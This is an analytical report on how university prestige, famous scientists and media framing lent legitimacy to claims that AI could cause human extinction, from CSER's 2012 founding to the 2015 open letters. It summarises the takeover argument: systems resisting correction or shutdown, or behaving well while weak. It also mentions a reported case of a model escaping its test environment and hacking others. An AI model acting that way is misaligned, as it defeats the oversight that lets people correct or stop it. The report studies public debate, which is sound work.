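# Institutional Prestige and the Public Legitimacy of AI Extinction Risk Claims

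## How prestige can make a contested claim respectable

The extinction risk claim holds that advanced AI could kill all humans or permanently end human control of the future. The usual argument is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the aims its builders intended. The argument continues that a system with other aims would have reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and that with enough skill at planning, persuasion and hacking, it would succeed. Critics dispute every one of these steps. Academics classify the claim under "existential risk", a category that also includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts.

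Outsiders cannot check the claim by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because there are none. The philosopher Huw Price writes in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) that catastrophic risks from new technology are novel and rare, that data are scarce, and that anyone who studies them has to speculate. So a newspaper reader or a member of parliament has to decide whose judgement to rely on.

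In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which draws on the answers of nearly 4,000 researchers, found that most worried about everyday uses of AI and were not preoccupied with apocalypse. These positions are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction deserves some priority and still worry mostly about other things. A smaller survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety research also worried least about catastrophe. Ignorance may make people complacent, or people who already worry may be more likely to read the safety literature. We can't tell which from a survey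 taken only once.

### Authority, legitimacy and uptake

A person has epistemic authority when others think they should take that person's word on factual questions. A claim has legitimacy when serious people and institutions may discuss it and act on it, whether or not they accept it. Legitimacy is easily confused with both authority and truth. Cold fusion shows how it differs from truth. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a news conference that they had found evidence of nuclear fusion in palladium electrodes. Most groups that tried to reproduce the result failed. Within months, according to Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) in *Gatekeeping*, scientists had come to regard the claims as "disreputable, as well as false". A false claim need not be disreputable, since journals regularly publish hypotheses that turn out wrong, and the scientists who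 proposed them keep their jobs. Famous supporters could likewise make the extinction risk claim respectable without persuading anyone else that it is true.

Legitimacy is hard to observe because it is an attitude. Uptake, the visible use of a claim by others, is easier to observe. There are three kinds of uptake, and each needs different evidence.

News coverage is the easiest evidence of legitimacy to count. The useful measures are the share of AI articles that discuss extinction and how each article presents the claim: whether it is the main subject or a passing line, who speaks for it, and whether the reporter treats it as a joke. Mocking articles count as coverage but are poor evidence of legitimacy.

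Official speech means ministers, legislators or regulators using the claim in their own words, in a transcript or a government document. When a scientist tells a parliamentary committee that AI may end humanity, the claim has been heard, but it doesn't become official speech until a minister or another official repeats it.

In policy or law, evidence that extinction risk was taken seriously has to be a text with consequences, such as a statute, a budget line or a public body's written mandate, and the text has to address catastrophe or loss of control. A law against discrimination by hiring software is AI policy, but it doesn't show that anyone in government took extinction risk seriously.

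### Who counts as an expert

Philosophers long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the possibility that evidence could prove a theory wrong. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) asked instead how scientists draw the line in practice, when jobs, money and public trust depend on it. He used the term boundary-work to describe how scientists select certain characteristics of science and present them in public to mark some other activity as non-science.

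Gieryn found that scientists do boundary-work for three purposes. The first is to expand their authority into another profession's domain, as the Victorian physicist John Tyndall did against the clergy. The second is to expel rivals who also claim to be scientists, with labels like "pseudo" and "amateur". The third is to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for bad consequences. For example, in 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences argued that the Soviet military had gained very little from open university research and much more from equipment purchases and espionage, so the government should leave the universities alone.

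His most relevant case is the expulsion of phrenology from Edinburgh science. Phrenologists read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and until at least 1820 the public regarded the city's leading phrenologists as real scientists. The anatomists of the medical school objected that phrenology meddled in religion, that its theories were too vague to test, and that its advocates preferred the opinion of crowds to that of experts. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted a phrenological theory about the cerebellum. George Combe, the movement's champion, replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science and that exact measurements were irrelevant to it. Hamilton challenged him to find one practising anatomist who would stake a reputation on the subject. Combe answered that the experts had already shown their contempt and could not judge fairly, compared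 himself to Galileo, and told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. He failed to get the university's chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to have a phrenological section. Physiologists later absorbed some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as one of them.

Both sides in Edinburgh claimed to hold the more scientific position. In the AI debate, likewise, someone who calls extinction warnings science fiction is doing boundary-work, and so is someone who says that only people who understand the latest models should have a say. Recognizing boundary-work does not show who is correct. Gieryn's later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, places the decisive moment outside the laboratory, in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms, where people use a rough mental map of what counts as science to decide whom to believe.

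The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about that work competently with people who do it, which a good science journalist or a long-serving official may acquire. Referred expertise is skill carried over from one field to another. A physicist who warns about AI may have interactional or referred expertise but lack contributory expertise. Galanos observes in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming, and that they influenced the debate on AI policy between 2014 and 2018.

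The scheme is hard to apply to extinction, because nobody has practical experience of it. An engineer who trains large models has contributory expertise in building them. That expertise may or may not extend to forecasting what much stronger systems would do to a society, and people on each side of the argument tend to take whichever view favours their own experts.

### What a famous name buys

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more than their share of credit for joint work and for discoveries that several people make at the same time. The name comes from the Gospel of Matthew, where those who already have are given more. Merton also thought that eminence affected which findings other scientists notice.

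The cleanest measurement comes from Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*. They took a finance paper by two members of the same institute: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 people to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, some no name at all. Of the researchers who answered an invitation that named Smith, 38.5% agreed to review the paper, against 30.7% for the anonymous version and 28.5% for Inoua's. The recommendations then differed far more:

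| Name on the manuscript | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

The laureate's name helped the paper get a hearing, and the paper was then judged more leniently. But this was only one paper, on an ordinary topic, by a laureate writing in his own discipline. A Nobel laureate in physics who warns about AI is in a different position.

A university's name seems to lend a claim much less credibility than a person's name does. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts with high-status or lower-status universities attached, and found only weak signs of bias. Bottesini and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?*, gave 181 journalists one-paragraph accounts of invented studies.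 Sample size affected how trustworthy and newsworthy the journalists found a study, but university prestige had no effect. The Journalist's Resource's *How do science journalists decide whether a psychology study is worth covering?* adds that the researchers recruited through the network of one journalist who had often written about unreliable psychology, so the participants were probably more skeptical than most journalists.

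I would be a mistake to carry that null result straight over to AI.

The journalists could look at a sample size, but an extinction forecast has none. Without that kind of evidence, a reader may rely more on the institution's name, though none of these experiments tested this.

Reputation can also keep a subject from being taken seriously. Price uses the phrase "reputation trap" for a subject that damages the standing of anyone who engages with it at all. Able researchers avoid it to protect their careers, so the remaining evidence comes from people already regarded as cranks. Few people read that evidence, and the lack of respectable work seems to confirm that the subject is worthless. Price, who co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, hoped that Cambridge's name and its distinguished supporters could act as a "reputational counterweight" for neglected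 risks.

Price's main example is cold fusion. In 2011 he and a physicist friend compared two unlikely claims from Italy. One team reported neutrinos that travelled faster than light, and an engineer named Andrea Rossi said he had a working cold fusion reactor. The friend thought the neutrino claim less improbable because respectable scientists had made it, but the result turned out to be an error caused by a loose optical cable. Rossi's claim also had some support from respectable scientists. Swedish and Italian physicists tested his device and reported heat they could not explain chemically, which Price found encouraging in 2015. By the end of 2017, after a lawsuit and a demonstration in Stockholm, Price had little confidence in the machine. The scientists' credentials were a poor guide to the truth in the first case and quite possibly in the second.

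Price grants that reputation traps are usually useful, since they keep scientists from chasing every fringe idea. He argues for weakening them where wrongly dismissing a claim would do great harm and wrongly entertaining it would do little. Wrongly dismissing an extinction risk could obviously do great harm, but it is less certain that wrongly entertaining one would do little. A seminar on a mistaken risk does little harm, but a law based on one may do more, and much of the later dispute over AI is about that harm.

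### The same warning in three stories

How people receive a warning also depends on the kind of story it appears in. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), the standard account, defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them easier to notice and remember. A frame can do one or more of four things: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman borrows a demonstration from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The option with a certain outcome was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200, but by 22% when it was described as letting 400 die.

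In a hypothetical example, a professor of computer science tells a conference that AI systems may resist shutdown within ten years, and asks companies to test for this before they release anything. Three reporters in the room write stories about the talk.

| | Science story | Business story | Safety story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "A leading computer scientist has a new account of how machines could come to resist shutdown." | "AI shares slipped after a prominent researcher questioned the industry's next products." | "Companies are releasing AI systems without testing whether people can turn them off, a professor warned." |
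| Problem | An open question about machines | Uncertainty for investors | Danger to the public |
| Cause | Gaps in theory | Doubts about the products and fear of new rules | Firms that skip tests |
| Judgement | The question deserves study | Prudent firms reassure their customers | Firms owe the public proof |
| Remedy | More research | Disclosure and predictable rules | Compulsory tests |
| Whose word counts | Other scientists | Analysts and executives | Inspectors and officials |

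The professor's publication record matters most in the first story. In the second, it matters because it moved the share price. In the third, a former inspector with no publications might be a better source than the professor.

Frames also affect which answers sound sensible. According to Entman, American news before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies, war now or sanctions with war probably later, and negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait fell outside "the bounds of acceptable discourse". Legitimacy in this report means something very close to falling within those bounds. But Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced its readers.

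### Why the effect of prestige is hard to isolate

If media coverage of AI extinction risk doubles in the year after a famous scientist endorses the claim, the endorsement may have caused the increase, but so may several other changes in the same period.

AI systems were also improving. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the extinction statement followed six months later, when millions of readers had just tried the technology. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a small study, suggests how much an event can matter. Focus groups registered their reactions to scripts about AI risk. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, all heads of AI companies, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the consultancy replaced the three names with an account of a real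 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect". However, the August script differed in other ways, and participants were not randomly assigned to versions, so the whole effect cannot be attributed to the incident.

The effect of money is harder to separate from that of prestige. The Cambridge centre won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation about three years after its founders began planning the centre. If Cambridge's name helped win the grant, and the grant paid for research that reporters then covered, prestige caused the coverage indirectly, through funding. In that case, an analyst who subtracts the effect of funding also subtracts part of the effect of prestige. The subtraction is right if the donors would have paid for the work anywhere.

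Campaigning also became more professional. Somebody has to draft a signed statement, collect the names and contact newspapers, and the effect of good press work can look like the influence of the signatories. By 2025 campaigners were testing their messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more readily than messages about extinction.

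Famous people may speak up because a subject has already become respectable, in which case their endorsement results from its legitimacy rather than creating it. Repeated coverage can also make a claim seem more and more plausible, no matter who spoke first, a process known as an availability cascade.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a public event at Harvard in March 2026. The median respondent put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, at 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards. Among those new to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them; among self-described experts, none raised them and 20% lowered them. But the 89 respondents had chosen to attend, and the event combined a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. There was also no comparison event without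 Harvard's name, so the results can't show how much, if at all, the name affected people's views.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would keep the words of a warning fixed and change only the name attached to it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) came close to this on a different subject in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or a negative message about AI and the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist, or to read nothing. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made hardly any difference. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive message raised it by about 20 points from either.

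The journalist in that experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had science behind them, and neither had a famous name. A version about extinction would need to attribute the warning to a wider range of sources: an anonymous author, an unknown AI researcher, a celebrated one, a celebrated physicist and a company employee. It would vary the framing separately. It would also ask separately whether the warning is true and whether a parliament ought to debate it. Most surveys merge these questions, but prestige might change answers to the second without changing answers to the first. Participants would need to include editors and legislators' staff, who decide what gets a hearing, as well as the general public.

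Experiments of this kind cannot reproduce ten years of backing from a university, so studying its effect requires historical evidence and rougher comparisons. Researchers can compare how coverage of extinction risk changed after an endorsement with how coverage of AI as a whole changed in the same weeks. They can also look for similar warnings that unknown people issued in the same month and see what happened to them. For laws, they can compare drafts from before and after a famous witness testified, and check whether the wording changed and whether the officials who changed it cited the witness as their reason.

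## 2012–2013: extinction risk becomes a university subject

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described a machine that could far outdo any human at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later worry about AI and extinction is about whether that condition would hold.

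Good had respectable credentials, but his idea reached the public mainly through futurists. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) trace it through Vernor Vinge, an academic and science fiction writer who warned in 1993 of "physical extinction", and Ray Kurzweil, who was far more cheerful and gave a date of 2045. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He first intended it to build a safe advanced AI, but it later turned to studying the dangers.

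The institute had trouble being believed. When GiveWell (2011), an organisation that evaluates charities, questioned the institute's representatives, they answered with endorsements, the biggest from the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They said Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found nobody. GiveWell's interviewer replied that a conversation with Tallinn might help. The next year GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A reply from inside the institute conceded that most of his objections were either correct, especially those about its past competence as an organisation, or ones it had never clearly answered in writing.

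The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked on the same dangers at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. It was funded with a small part of a gift of over £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, then the largest in the university's history, according to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). In an insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg recalls that academic funders prefer subjects with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and that the institute began with none of these. Bostrom and his three paid researchers felt bound to write papers that were "academically legible". Many were about the ethics of human enhancement, because a European grant paid for that work. AI became a main subject only around 2011.

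### What each founder brought

On 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, to cover biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. Its founders were Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013), a New York Times essay, recounts a taxi ride that Price shared with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge. He already knew Rees, who had written about threats to human survival, and decided he could be "a kind of catalyst between these two activists".

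Price contributed his professorship and a way into the university. Rees was Astronomer Royal, a former president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords. Tallinn had money and had helped build Skype. When Price took him to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with distant grandchildren. Price was impressed that a man with "his feet so firmly on the ground in the industry" was so worried. But writing software for video calls gives a person little basis for judging whether machines will outthink people. None of the three did AI research, so all three had what Collins and Evans call referred expertise.

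Rees, the founder with the most scientific prestige, committed himself least on AI. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it, and compared belief in a coming singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. In 2012 biological risks still worried him most. He told the American radio station WNYC that computer networks might develop a mind of their own, and that this may or may not be science fiction.

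Price wrote that he did not "claim any great expertise" on AI and had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. He also mentioned a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria and found AI risk far-fetched by comparison.

Price instead offered a philosopher's argument, most of which does not depend on knowing how AI systems work. He reasoned that human intelligence has its present level and shape because of biological accidents, since the brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy. That intelligence explains why people dominate other species. He thought technology would probably get around the biological limits, either by altering human minds or by building machines that match them. People would then lose the one advantage that has kept them in charge, and Price saw no compelling grounds for confidence that this would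 turn out well for them.

Price answered two objections. To people who doubted that a machine could ever really think, he replied that the danger lies in what a machine can control. An automated furniture factory that took over resources people need would be dangerous, he said, even if it could never write philosophy. To those who pointed to AI's poor record up to then, he replied that the brain proves intelligence can be produced, and he challenged them to name the stage of evolution, from fish onwards, at which biology did something no machine could do.

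This makes the danger hard to rule out, but it gives no date or probability and puts the burden of proof on anyone who feels safe. A reader who wanted to know whether the matter was urgent in 2013 had little to rely on except the judgement of the founders, who disagreed.

### Moving the boundary in the open

Price openly wanted the subject to have Cambridge's standing. He told the Associated Press that it "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern" and that the founders were trying "to push it forward in the respectable scientific community". Newspapers and websites around the world drew on the agency's report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012). In the university's own announcement, Price asked what better place than Cambridge to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". He said that if there were serious risks, "sociological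 reasons" keeping them from serious study would be an additional danger.

The scientists in Gieryn's cases did their boundary-work while claiming only to describe science, but Price said there was a boundary and that he meant to move it. He also started from a better position than the phrenologist George Combe because he already had a university chair. Combe had turned to popular audiences, whereas the Cambridge founders first recruited prominent experts in science, law and computing as advisers.

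They also distinguished their concern from Hollywood's version. Price spoke of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". He compared people's position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment, not because humans are hostile to them.

Price may have been wrong to blame social reasons for the neglect. Burden and colleagues, though sympathetic to the field, call Rees's doubts in 2003 "perfectly reasonable" because the ideas he was judging had neither a formal framework nor observations behind them. If that was why scientists stayed away, the subject needed evidence more than support, and a prestigious university could help only by funding research. Burden and colleagues describe the field as maturing from "pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". Their chapter appeared in a book that Rees co-edited,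 so this description is also boundary-work by people with a stake in whether the field counts as rigorous.

### The Terminator coverage

The centre received publicity before it had produced any research. In a thread on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often discuss AI risk, the Oxford institute's project manager wrote that the new centre had no employees yet, was still raising seed money, and had just run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign. The thread, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), put the number of news sources on Google News at 119.

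Most of the stories referred to *The Terminator*. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* described a centre for "Terminator studies". HuffPost's *Robogeddon* announced an investigation of killer robots, and the technology site The Register wrote of Cambridge "boffins" and the "RISE of the MACHINES". The BBC ran a photograph of the Terminator above *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, and reported that the scientists thought it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns of a robot uprising. In the Associated Press interview, Price had called it dangerous to dismiss the concerns, but he was talking about machines that have no hostility toward people.

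A LessWrong user checked the 16 stories linked in the thread. Eight carried a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist's report, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*. The sample included only stories that another user had happened to link, but the pattern is strong enough to be credible despite this limitation.

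Much of this coverage was mocking, so it is weak evidence of legitimacy, but the jokes were mostly in the headlines and pictures. In the articles themselves, Fox News introduced Rees as one of the world's leading cosmologists and quoted him and Price at length, and The Register said that "actual real scientists" had theorised about the danger. A French article, *La destruction de l'humanité par la technologie*, reported that the destruction of humanity by technology had become a university discipline, which was the message the founders wanted to send. The founders' titles helped get them quoted but had much less influence on how the stories were framed.

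Other writers were more reserved. The science site io9, in *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence*, was "anxious to see if Price and his colleagues will be taken seriously". Brooks (2012), in *Waiting for the end of the world*, a New Statesman column, called Rees "a former president of the Royal Society and noted doom-monger". Brooks wrote that engineers had been trying to make self-aware machines for decades without success, and that supervolcanoes were scarier. He also objected that such projects concentrate on disasters that would mainly hit rich countries, while the people of Tuvalu, who face rising seas, might list different ones.

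The LessWrong thread also allows a rough comparison, because its author remarked that neither Bostrom's institute at Oxford nor Yudkowsky's institute often got this kind of attention. Yudkowsky's had no university behind it, but Oxford is at least as prestigious as Cambridge, so a famous university cannot have been enough by itself. Cambridge also had Rees, the Skype connection and an organised press campaign, and a launch is more newsworthy than the continued existence of an institute. A single launch isn't enough evidence to separate these causes.

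### What Cambridge claimed in 2021

For the UK's 2021 research assessment, universities submitted case studies of research that had changed something outside academia. Panels graded them, and the grades helped decide how much public research money each university received. Cambridge's philosophers submitted *Existential Risk*, a case study of the centre. It is a self-assessment written to win funding, so they had a strong incentive to make the centre's influence look large. They wrote that its research and lobbying had led governments, policymakers and AI businesses around the world to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it.

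| Claimed effect | Evidence offered | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A parliamentary group and a draft bill on future generations | Testimonials from the group's coordinator and its co-chair | Long-term policy and technological risks |
| "Significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI | The advice the centre sent in | AI policy in general |
| Contributions to UN talks | The final report of a UN meeting | Autonomous and biological weapons |
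| A report commissioned by the Finnish government | Testimonial from a professor of international relations | Existential risk in general |
| Part of the background to a papal encyclical | The encyclical | Climate change |
| OpenAI's decision to delay publishing some results | Testimonial from a coalition of AI organisations | Misuse of AI by people |

The best-documented example is the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Such groups are informal bodies through which MPs and peers with a shared interest hold meetings and publish reports, but the groups have no power to make law. The centre's researchers supervised a 2018 paper that recommended creating the group, then set it up with members of several parties and ran its secretariat for the first year. They also spoke at its events on technological risk, and one of them wrote the report on those events. The coordinator testified,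 plausibly, that the group would not exist without the centre's research. But because the same people proposed the group, organised it and supplied its speakers, its existence is weak evidence of how many other politicians took the subject seriously. Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, also credited the centre with his campaign for a Future Generations Bill, which was still a draft when Cambridge made its submission.

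The main AI item is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report written with the Oxford institute and others. It covers the use of AI for hacking, physical attacks or propaganda, and suggests that researchers assess the risks before they publish. In early 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results, and Cambridge counted this as a response to the report. The timing fits, but the supporting testimonial comes from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition, and not from OpenAI. OpenAI employees also helped write the report, so the company may have been acting on a view its own staff already held. As proof of the report's reach in government, the university cited a House of Lords committee and an American public-private programme, both of which had mentioned it in a footnote.

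Much of the other evidence has similar limits. Of the 12 supporting items, six are testimonials and two more are documents that the centre itself wrote. A copy of the advice sent to the European Commission shows that the centre gave advice, but to show influence, the university would have needed a passage of the white paper that changed afterwards. Cambridge took credit for inspiring the government to commission the Finnish report, while Sandberg traces the report to a workshop that the Finnish foreign ministry held with a project linked to the Oxford institute. As for the encyclical, the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired the Cambridge centre, did speak to the Pope about climate change, but he was eminent long before the centre existed and might well have had that conversation without it.

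None of the AI entries describes a measure against extinction or loss of control. The university had announced a centre that would take "extinction-level" risks seriously, and the press had treated it as a centre for killer robots. By 2021 its philosophers could point to meetings with officials and to work on future generations, weapons, climate and misuse. Officials had taken up existential risk as a broad category. This gave people who worried about AI extinction a respectable place to work and some contacts in government, but the document shows no government acting on the extinction risk claim itself.

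### Oxford closes its institute

The older institute in Oxford grew quickly after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and at its peak it had about 40 staff. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted a book by Toby Ord, one of the institute's researchers, in a United Nations speech mainly about climate change.

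By then the faculty had frozen the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the university closed the institute. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds". Sandberg reports that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

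Sandberg admits that the institute did not invest enough in university politics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before becoming the Cambridge centre's first executive director, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a racist email he had written in 1996, because a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. He told Ough that the university attributed the closure to a lack of capacity to manage the institute, and denied that the email had played any part. Outsiders still connected the closure with race. The student newspaper Cherwell titled its report *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*. Nearly all of this account comes from the institute's side, since the faculty's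 chair declined to be interviewed and the university would only repeat a short statement.

Bostrom understood that Oxford's own eccentricity protected his institute from ridicule. In a 2018 poem he pictured his colleagues as superheroes whose costumes "blend in with the scholarly gowns". In the early years the institute kept this protection by publishing papers that other philosophers could recognise as philosophy. Later, donors who shared its aims gave it money with few conditions, so it had less need to please the faculty, but the faculty still controlled the contracts. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". A similar but more conventional institute under the same faculty was still open when Ough wrote.

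The closure did no obvious harm to the extinction risk claim. It came less than a year after the extinction statement of May 2023, and the institute noted in its parting message, with some pride, that AI companies and government agencies now worked on its subjects. Its staff had discussed leaving Oxford to save the institute, but were reluctant to give up the association with the university. The AI governance team had left in 2021 to get away from the faculty's rules, and it continued as the Centre for the Governance of AI after the institute closed.

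## 2014–2018: famous scientists warn and AI researchers answer

In April 2014, seventeen months after Cambridge announced its centre, four scientists published a short article on the dangers of AI. The best known was the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at MIT, and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize. The University of Cambridge (2014) publicised the article and noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the centre's advisory board.

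The Huffington Post was the first to publish the four scientists' article, and by 22 April Wei had quoted it on his blog in *We should take Skynet seriously*. On 1 May The Independent republished it as *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a reference to a new Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine mind. The scientists wrote that dismissing such machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history".

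The scientists argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. Superhuman machines could set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described, and might then outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether it could be controlled at all. The scientists compared the world's response to hearing from aliens that they would arrive in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on. They complained that there was little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes, including those at Cambridge and Oxford. They did not propose regulating AI research.

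The Independent's headline began with Hawking's name. TechRadar's was *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. Both outlets named the other three authors lower down, but a reader who saw only the headlines would have thought that Hawking, a physicist, had written the article alone. Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI, but he got less attention than Hawking.

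### Bostrom's book and its famous readers

That July, Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, a long and difficult book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that sets out in full the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. Bostrom argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable machine need not care about people, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources. He also warned that a machine whose abilities grew quickly could become too powerful to correct before anyone noticed a problem, especially if it behaved well while it was still weak.

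The book reached far more readers than such books normally do. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, described it as a New York Times bestseller with endorsements from Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in early August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, answering a question at an MIT aerospace symposium, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon" and that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. The April article had contained no call for such oversight.

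On 2 December the BBC broadcast an interview with Hawking. Asked about his new writing and speech software, which used a simple form of AI, he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because people evolve too slowly to compete with machines that redesign themselves. The BBC's report also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a long time. The following month, Gates told Reddit users that he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

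Musk's remark about the demon and Hawking's about the human race, both spoken in reply to questions, became the standard quotations. Readers could see from them that two famous men were frightened, but had to read Bostrom to learn much about why.

By the end of 2014 the media were "buzzing with concerns", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Hawking and Musk surely account for some of this, but AI had also become news in its own right. In 2012 a neural network (a program that learns from examples) had far outperformed its rivals at recognising objects in photographs, and in January 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI. Nobody can say how widely newspapers would have covered Bostrom's book without those events.

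### Two open letters in 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped set up, published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. They reused, almost word for word, a sentence about the good that AI might bring from the April 2014 article, but they left out the sentence about the last event in human history and did not mention extinction. A longer attached document listed research topics, including unemployment, the law on driverless cars, computer security and ways to check that software works. It also discussed the possibility of losing control of very intelligent machines.

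The request was so mild that people who disagreed about extinction could all sign. Hawking and Musk signed, and so did many leading AI researchers. One was Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who later dismissed fears of a takeover as "old and overblown". Yet the Daily Mail reported that Hawking and Musk had signed a letter warning of a "robot uprising". A few days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, which made it even easier to read the letter as a statement of his own fears.

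The second letter, which the institute released in July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, was about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. They feared an arms race that would make such weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and useful for assassinations or for killing members of a particular ethnic group. These weapons would do exactly what their owners wanted, so the danger differs from the one in Bostrom's book. The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers did not want others to "tarnish their field" by building weapons, because a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI.

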